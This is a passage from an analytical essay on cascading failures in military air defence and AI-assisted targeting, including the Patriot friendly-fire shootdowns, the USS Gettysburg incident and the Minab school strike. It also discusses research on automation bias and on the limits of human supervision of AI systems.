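The Army had seen both weaknesses before the war. The Board said that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory review, reports that tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the test results were not incorporated into crew training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focus on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills crews needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

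Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, killing no one. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

Patriot had classified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. When several Patriot radars near each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a missile that did not exist. Each radar could be working properly, and an engineer who tested one alone would not have seen the problem.

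| Link in the chain | Kind | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado:** the missile criteria also fitted aircraft | Design choice | Yes, tests had shown misclassification |
| The aircraft's IFF failed | Machine fault | Mode 4's general weakness, but not this fault |
| The cockpit gave no warning of the failure | Design choice | Not to the crew |
| The battery lacked Mode 1 codes and full communications | Human act | The missing equipment, yes |
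| Planners ignored Patriot's firing arcs when they set the return route | Human act | Unclear |
| The crew fired within about a minute | Human act | Yes, they had trained to fire early |
| **F/A-18:** neighbouring radars created a false missile track | Design choice | Probably not during development |

*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 Patriot engagements, or 25 percent. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. The difference seems to be the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery was the target and did not fire.

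Neither percentage measures how often Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. As with the rare missile boats in the harbour example, a high share of Patriot's targets were wrong because real targets were scarce. The Board similarly noted that 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely errors could lead to a shootdown.

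### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Super Hornet fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. Another passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

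Two systems, Link 16 and IFF (identification friend or foe), should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16, a network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked poorly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, though it came back before the shooting. IFF sometimes displayed old information. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF data also sometimes failed to correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into a shared air picture. When that happened, a jet's friendly reply might not be attached to the right track.

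The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was faulty, so they could mistake a missing friendly signal for information about the aircraft when it was a sign of trouble with their own equipment. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with the valve light.

Other sources of information were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and had restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

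The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's attack on Yemen. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges. Later, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew tagged the two approaching jets as "unknown".

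The investigation found that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop. The cruiser had fired at both jets within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have protected the second jet, but a slower one could still have prevented further shots.

| Link in the chain | Kind | Known beforehand? |
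|---|---|---|
| IFF did not match the shared air picture | Machine fault | Yes, but not to the sailors on watch |
| Link 16 worked poorly and failed that evening | Machine fault | Yes |
| The cruiser reduced radar coverage for a helicopter | Human act | Yes |
| The Hawkeye's radar had problems | Machine fault | Unclear |
| The cruiser rarely operated with the group | Human act | Yes |
| The Houthis responded early | Chance event, from the Navy's side | No |
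| The crew tagged the jets "unknown" and the captain fired | Human act | No |
| Nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes | Human act | No |

The Navy later discovered that the IFF defect extended beyond cruisers. A senior officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", which made it a common-cause weakness. By December 2025 the Navy had started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including the IFF problem. The corrections were still under way.

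### The losses of 2026

Two later incidents add little to this evidence so far. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) mentions the shootdown but gives no cause.

On 4 December 2026 the US Air Force lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, though the pilot survived. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the other aircraft was probably also an F-16, and that both were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones. This was therefore not a failure of a ship or a ground battery. The full investigation continues, and the incident cannot yet be counted as a cascade or an AI failure.

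### Normal accidents or preventable ones

The Navy concluded that the decision to fire on the Super Hornets was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Officials took the same view of three other accidents during the Truman's deployment, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). These conclusions seem to conflict with the idea of normal accidents, which Scharre applied to the Patriot shootdowns.

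The details of the Gettysburg case mostly support the Navy's view. Unlike in Perrow's normal accidents, somebody knew about most of the faults, and each fault removed evidence that the jets were friendly. It was predictable that a ship whose IFF system and data link were both unreliable might mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

Nobody had added these risks together. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Other ships also had the IFF defect without shooting down a friendly aircraft, so an inspector who found only that defect could not have known it would lead to a shootdown. Perrow warned about this problem with hindsight. Because of it, calling the shootdown "preventable" is less reassuring than it sounds.

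The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 fits Perrow's theory better, because the false track came from an unexpected interaction between working radars. The Vincennes is a mixed case. No one could have predicted that another ship would reuse track number 4474 for a descending aircraft within minutes, but designers knew that Aegis changed track numbers automatically, and an alert would have covered every such coincidence.

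The Tornado's loss shows that an accident can be both likely and preventable. The general who asked for Hawley's review wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where the Patriot shootdowns were almost inevitable. The answer lay mainly in known test results and training habits, and the Army could have acted on both. On this reading, a serious accident was likely because the Army had not fixed these weaknesses, rather than because the technology made one unavoidable.

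Official accounts may also place too much blame on the crew. The public summary in the U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg incident to poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion. It omits the faults in IFF and Link 16, although the full investigation describes them at length. *Machine Failing* found a similar imbalance in the Vincennes report, which mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

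### From written rules to learned components

Because Patriot followed written rules, the British inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A learned classifier has no written criteria, so engineers would have to test it on many flight paths to find out which aircraft it mistakes for missiles, and repeat the tests after retraining it.

A learned component might still do better than broad rules at telling a landing aircraft from a missile, since it can weigh many details of a track at once. But real attacks provide far too few examples to train it on, with only nine missiles in a whole campaign, so developers would rely heavily on simulated attacks, which may differ from real ones. If IFF worked in nearly all the training data, the model might also learn to depend on it and make confident mistakes when IFF failed.

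Hawley notes that Patriot's developers kept looking for technical fixes for misclassification, including more use of AI, while the crews remained uninformed about the problem. A better classifier might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have shown the Vincennes crew that track number 4474 had been reassigned to another aircraft, or attached a lost IFF reply to the right track aboard the Gettysburg. Any learned component that used those tracks as input would have started with the same false information as the crews.

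## How stale data passed through AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country, while classes were in session. The false information in this case was a military database entry that had been out of date for about ten years, whereas the false information aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg was only minutes or hours old. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to plan strikes at the time, but its role in the error is still disputed.

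Sources differ on the death toll. The Minab prosecutor's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 killed and 95 wounded; its researchers identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

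### What Maven does with old and new data

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to have algorithms search drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place, as Shabibi recounts. Palantir built the Maven Smart System on Gotham, a platform it also sells to police forces and companies. Planners click and drag items on one screen, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for the planners. The system can also suggest targets and compare ways to strike them.

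Maven uses both live sensor data and records that analysts made long before. A moving missile launcher has to be detected afresh, while a base that has stood in one place for decades is already in the records. Albergotti reports that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a "deliberate target", one that staff choose in advance. It probably came from a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had built up over decades and that military lawyers review.

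Commanders decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that vetting is optional. A commander who approves a strike without vetting relies on the record as it stands.

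### From a fence in 2016 to a strike in 2026

Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base on the same site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 clearly showed many people playing in the school yard. CNN described these images in July 2026, and Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) summarised CNN's report in Chinese.

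An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting its database entry. The Decoder takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, which also found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one.

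The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

In the harbour example, a direct connection between programs spread a wrong label. At Minab, the more serious problem was a missing connection, which kept a correction from spreading while the old entry could still reach strike planning. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Central Command officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

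Both databases contained warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly, so analysts first updated the targets they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft.

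That was a reasonable way to protect US troops, but it meant that the information on lower-priority sites was out of date when the war began. Their entries were also the most likely to be missing a change from military to civilian use, because nobody had looked at them closely for years.

Maven's role in the next step is less certain. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven reportedly adopted the database's wrong classification of the building. Earlier reports said that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear from public accounts whether the school was one of them or planners took the site directly from the prepared list.

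Human reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, which would probably have shown the new walls and entrance. But reviewers request that comparison only when they suspect a problem, and they had little reason to suspect one because the entry listed the site as a base. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison.

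Public accounts also do not show whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting or whether specialists in civilian harm assessed the site. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip the vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, but did not say whether the cuts came before the strike.

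### An investigation that remains unpublished

Within a week of the strike on the school, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation under a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace this stage, but another source told CNN that both could have gone ahead together.

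Central Command also let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Those interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. As with the warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, people who needed to know about a fault may not have heard of it in time.

The outside general submitted a report in April. The US official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, separately asked what formal procedures analysts have for raising doubts about a target and why the school had stayed on the list.

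In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" for regarding the strike as a US war crime. Its members considered the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the database out of date was worse than simple carelessness. The State Department dismissed their report as lacking credibility.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had told staff not to release the military's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News's account of the Bloomberg story, the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. The United States has said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its own strikes on the base. Public knowledge of the military's findings therefore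 comes from people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

### The dispute over AI's role

In March, officials and former officers mostly blamed people. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show the US military carried out the strike. The Post described the probable cause as an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources said analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had missed or failed to record public information about the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can search far more material than an analyst can.

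The "overreliance on AI" in the unpublished report could be compatible with this account, though the two seem to conflict. AI did not create the wrong entry. The school had its own fence and entrance by 2016, before Maven reached US forces in the field in December 2017. People recorded the site as military and then failed to correct the entry. Software could still have passed the entry along, and people could have trusted the result too much.

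Without the full report, it is unclear what "overreliance" means. It might mean that officers accepted Maven's recommendations without checking them, as the Patriot operator did in 2003, or that staff assumed the software had already compared the entry with recent images. Training would be the obvious remedy for the first problem, while the second calls for a display showing which checks the software has made.

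Maven could not correct the official databases, and its operators added functions to reassess the underlying intelligence only after the strike. The claim that AI could have prevented the strike may well be right about what software can do with current images and an internet search, but it is better evidence for what Maven might do in future than for what it did in February.

### Whether a slower process would have caught the error

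Nobody had corrected the entry in about ten years, despite several slow peacetime reviews. Old data was also a problem before the military had Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old.

In a much older case that did not involve AI, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that staff had used an unsound method to locate the agency, that no military or intelligence database contained the embassy's correct location, and that no review had caught either mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996, so a slower review of the same records would probably have missed the error too.

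Newer images might not have been enough. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and already showed the fence. Someone still had to compare it with an older image or look up what the building was.

But the system warned that the data was out of date before anyone fired a missile, and the warnings were bypassed in haste. Two of CNN's sources said that the decision to bypass them contributed directly to the strike. An analyst who followed the warning and looked at the December images would have had a good chance of noticing the people in the yard.

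There may have been time to update the targets. If 1,000 targets needed updating and each took an analyst two hours, 25 analysts working eight-hour days could have finished in ten days. The two hours are only an illustration, and difficult sites could take much longer, but the administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators' letter. Commanders could also have struck the updated targets first and left the rest for later. Buildings would still have been there, but people and equipment may leave a base once a war has begun, so waiting would have had a military disadvantage.

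| Check | What it could have revealed | What reportedly happened | Did haste matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note, 2019 | The building had become a school | It stayed in an unlinked tool | No |
| Later reviews of the site | The fence and separate entrance | Staff left the entry unchanged | Probably not |
| Warnings in the databases | The information was out of date | Commanders bypassed them | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
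| Optional target vetting | Weak intelligence behind the target | Unclear whether it took place | Unclear |
| Review in the last 48 hours | Changes between old and new images | Unclear whether anyone compared them | Unclear |
| Assessment of civilian harm | Children next to the base | Unclear whether it took place | Unclear, but staff were few by August |

CNN's sources described pressure from Pentagon leaders, and Maven may have made it easier to give in to that pressure. When software lets a planner prepare a strike in minutes, the hours spent checking old intelligence become the main delay, and a commander in a hurry has more to gain by skipping them. Before such software, some checking could happen while staff assembled the strike by hand. This effect is plausible, but the published evidence does not show that it occurred at Minab.

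Speed also raises the number of errors when the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is really a civilian building, a campaign against 1,000 targets will include one such mistake on average. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which at that rate would include 13 mistakes. To keep the expected number at one, the military would have had to make its checks 13 times as effective. Albergotti, who is otherwise optimistic about automation, also warns that it could produce deadly errors at scale.

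A slower process of the same quality might therefore also have led to a strike on the school. Acting on the warnings that the process produced would have made the strike much less likely, with or without AI.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

Shabibi's analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, published in November 2026, examines whether AI made targeting in Somalia more or less accurate overall, which a single strike cannot show. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed, after engineers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than more prominent wars such as Afghanistan.

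The analysis relates the introduction of Maven to the civilian harm that followed. The US military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes that used them with strikes that did not. Comparing one period with another is weaker because, among other changes, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, which could have increased civilian harm with or without Maven.

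For this reason, we can learn little about the software from the finding that harm rose. The lack of evidence for an improvement is more useful, because supporters of military AI often claim one, and this finding puts the burden of proof on them. But the models of 2017 were poor, and analysts soon stopped using the ones whose labels flickered. If nobody relied on the software, its arrival could hardly have affected the accuracy of strikes, and its early record is a weak guide to Maven in 2026.

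The military defends AI-assisted targeting partly because software is fast and partly because it can combine large amounts of information. Both advantages are real, and a program that detected a playground beside a supposed base would save lives. The Pentagon could show that this happens in practice by publishing the share of targets that were correctly identified in strikes with and without AI assistance. It has released no such comparison, although its own damage assessments should contain much of the data.

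### Changes to targeting after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting in September. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

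Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it does not come from the faulty database. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target entries with services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any mismatch. That would have been a simple way to question the entry for Minab. An enemy could exploit this check by listing a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should not automatically remove a target.

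Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. This limit protects records that many units use from the program's mistakes, but it also means a person has to copy each correction from one system to the other. At Minab, a correct note stayed in the wrong system for almost seven years. If staff reject a target in Maven without correcting its database entry, the same error may return in the next plan.

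Commanders could also go ahead despite the new flags, as they did in February when the databases already identified the information as out of date. An interlock that prevented approval until an analyst had updated the entry would be harder to ignore, though commanders would want a way around it in an emergency. The reported changes include flags and stricter procedures, but no such interlock.

Someone also has to examine what the software flags. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, after two decades of military focus on counterterrorism. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

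Central Command will struggle to judge whether the changes work unless it looks for civilian harm. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions and had one active investigation into civilian casualties. One official who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran and asked how the single remaining specialist, who had not finished the Yemen cases, would get through them.

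## Why human supervisors often cannot stop a cascade

People gave the order to fire in each of the air defence shootdowns, and commanders approved the strike on the school in Minab. A supervisor can stop a cascade only by completing four tasks before the harm becomes irreversible:

*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

All times are measured from the moment the fault occurs. The total response time can be too long even when the last two tasks take seconds. At Three Mile Island, closing the backup valve was easy, but the crew took more than two hours to think of it. Aboard the Gettysburg, the problem was how little time there was to intervene, because the cruiser fired at both jets within about a minute.

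### Sixty recommendations an hour

Suppose an operator in the harbour gets one recommendation a minute and needs three minutes to check each one properly, because she has to open the original image, compare it with the radar and look up the vessel's history. The software acts on each recommendation after five minutes unless she objects. She finishes the first check with two minutes to spare and the second just in time. She finishes the third two minutes after the software has acted.

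If the software waits for her approval instead, nothing happens before she has checked it, so the time condition holds for every recommendation. But she can check only 20 of the 60 that arrive each hour. After an hour, 40 are waiting, and a new one would wait two hours. A commander who expects an attack in ten minutes will not accept that delay. To keep up, she could give each recommendation one minute, which is too short for a proper check, or check 20 and approve the rest unread. If three of the 60 are wrong and she picks her 20 at random, she will on average examine one of the three.

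She could do better by starting with the recommendations in which the software has least confidence. This works only if the confidence scores are reliable, unlike those of the Air Force's experimental program.

Three operators could just keep up with a steady flow, but any burst of work would leave a queue they might never clear. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and checks that vary in length, the average recommendation waits about a minute and a half with four operators and about 20 seconds with five. With four, each operator is idle a quarter of the time, which is hard to defend in a program whose selling point is that 20 people can do the work of 2,000.

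### Alarms, lost skill and sudden handovers

False alarms take up operators' time and lead them to expect that the next alarm will also be false. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several fields and describes how excessive warnings make medical staff slower to respond to critical ones. An alarm system that catches every fault but sounds a hundred times a day can therefore be worse than one that misses a few faults.

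In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the same operator to do whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who rarely takes control will be out of practice when the plant is in trouble. More reliable automation gives its supervisors less practice, so they need more training. Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

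She added that early results can mislead, because the first supervisors of an automated plant used to run it by hand and later ones never have. The same could happen in targeting, where many of today's reviewers learned to read imagery before Maven existed.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports how often doctors in Poland found bowel growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they carried out without the AI. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

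Operators take longer to diagnose a failure when they have to take over suddenly. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from failing automation has no such time. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. Lowering the nose early enough would have ended the stall, but French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised it.

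### Checking a system against its own output

An operator who opens the track of the mislabelled fishing boat sees the words "missile boat", a hostile symbol and a high place on the danger list. All three come from the camera's label, so they agree even when the label is wrong. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar difficulty with their own IFF.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. An autopilot may hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing, until it can no longer compensate and disconnects, leaving the pilot to fly an aircraft already close to a stall.

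One common remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. Ahmed and colleagues report that detailed explanations can overload busy users and make them more likely to simply accept the advice. The explanation also comes from the system the operator is supposed to check. The original image is better evidence, but opening and studying it takes up a large part of the three minutes, so an operator in a hurry is likely to skip that step first.

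### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often students missed problems in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the instruments, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one.

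*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a security task, which tested how people respond to right and wrong advice. Participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, who judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

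People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but extensive familiarity seems to make them more careful.

These percentages include responses to both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance more than bias. The participants also had little to lose by deferring to an adviser, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

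Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

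This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The statistical adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

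Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, since good and bad advice were equally common with or without it. Such descriptions need to be accurate if officers respond to them.

Both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45 percent of the rounds compared. This rate may overstate distrust among the cadets. Their sample has 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

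A trial with doctors gives less reason for confidence in training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. The doctors had over an hour for the six cases, so having only seconds to decide cannot explain the difference.

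These results don't measure how often an officer in combat would approve a wrong target. The cadets made one decision at a time at a screen, with no incoming missile and no superior asking why the list was late. Fear and tiredness might make real officers rely more on the software, but the prospect of killing someone might make them check more carefully. The cadets also worked alone, so the results don't show what happens in a command post, where a colleague may notice the mistake or everyone may assume that somebody else has checked.

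The laboratory rates are probably too low for military systems in actual use. The aircraft adviser was wrong half the time, and operators would soon stop using a military system that did so badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has a sensible reason not to spend three minutes on the next one.

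### When people catch the error

The same cadets rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one when they could see the aircraft for themselves. During the false alarm of June 1980, US commanders had independent satellite and radar data, a few minutes to compare them, and the authority to call off the alert, and all three mattered. The captain of the Sides was right about Flight 655 but had no authority over the decision to fire.

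A supervisor's distrust of the machine can also lead to deaths. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British destroyer Glasgow detected Argentine attack aircraft and warned the rest of the fleet. Staff on the carrier Invincible had dealt with a series of false alarms and dismissed this warning as another one. Minutes later a missile hit the destroyer Sheffield, and 20 of her crew died. Failures aboard the Sheffield contributed as well.

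Kahn and colleagues are only partly right to count the Vincennes as a case of distrust. They argue that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its output, but more trust in Aegis would have helped with the airliner's altitude and done harm with the military IFF code.

### Whether approval amounts to control

A congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 addressed the same problem. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), called the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" a growing concern. According to Oliverio, witnesses told members of Congress that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

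Two of the witnesses' organisations had already said what they want. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of military systems stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". This is close to a legal wording of the time condition. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain.

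The critics' main evidence is the pace of the war with Iran. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) questions how much checking was possible when US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The number alone does not show that checking was impossible, because 1,000 checks at three minutes each take 50 hours, which seven people could finish in a single shift. Updating old entries like the one for Minab would take far longer.

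The Pentagon says people already make the decisions. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes, and officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself. The word "appropriate" usefully allows for different situations, since a missile defence crew with one minute cannot follow the same procedure as planners with a week. But it sets no minimum for how much time or information people must have.

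It is unclear how far this policy still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement, but in July Axios described it as existing policy. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems. On that reading, the directive would not govern Maven's recommendations even if it remained fully in force.

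Much of the disagreement comes from using "control" to mean both responsibility for a strike and the ability to recognise a mistake. Approval establishes who is responsible, which matters for discipline and the law, but it does not show that the person could have recognised a mistake. Exercises with known false tracks could test this if the Pentagon published the share of false tracks and the share of correct recommendations that officers reject. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because the software may be good or nobody may be checking.

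The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would make the Pentagon name the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force with AI-enabled systems. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) welcomes the bill's focus on who is responsible but argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

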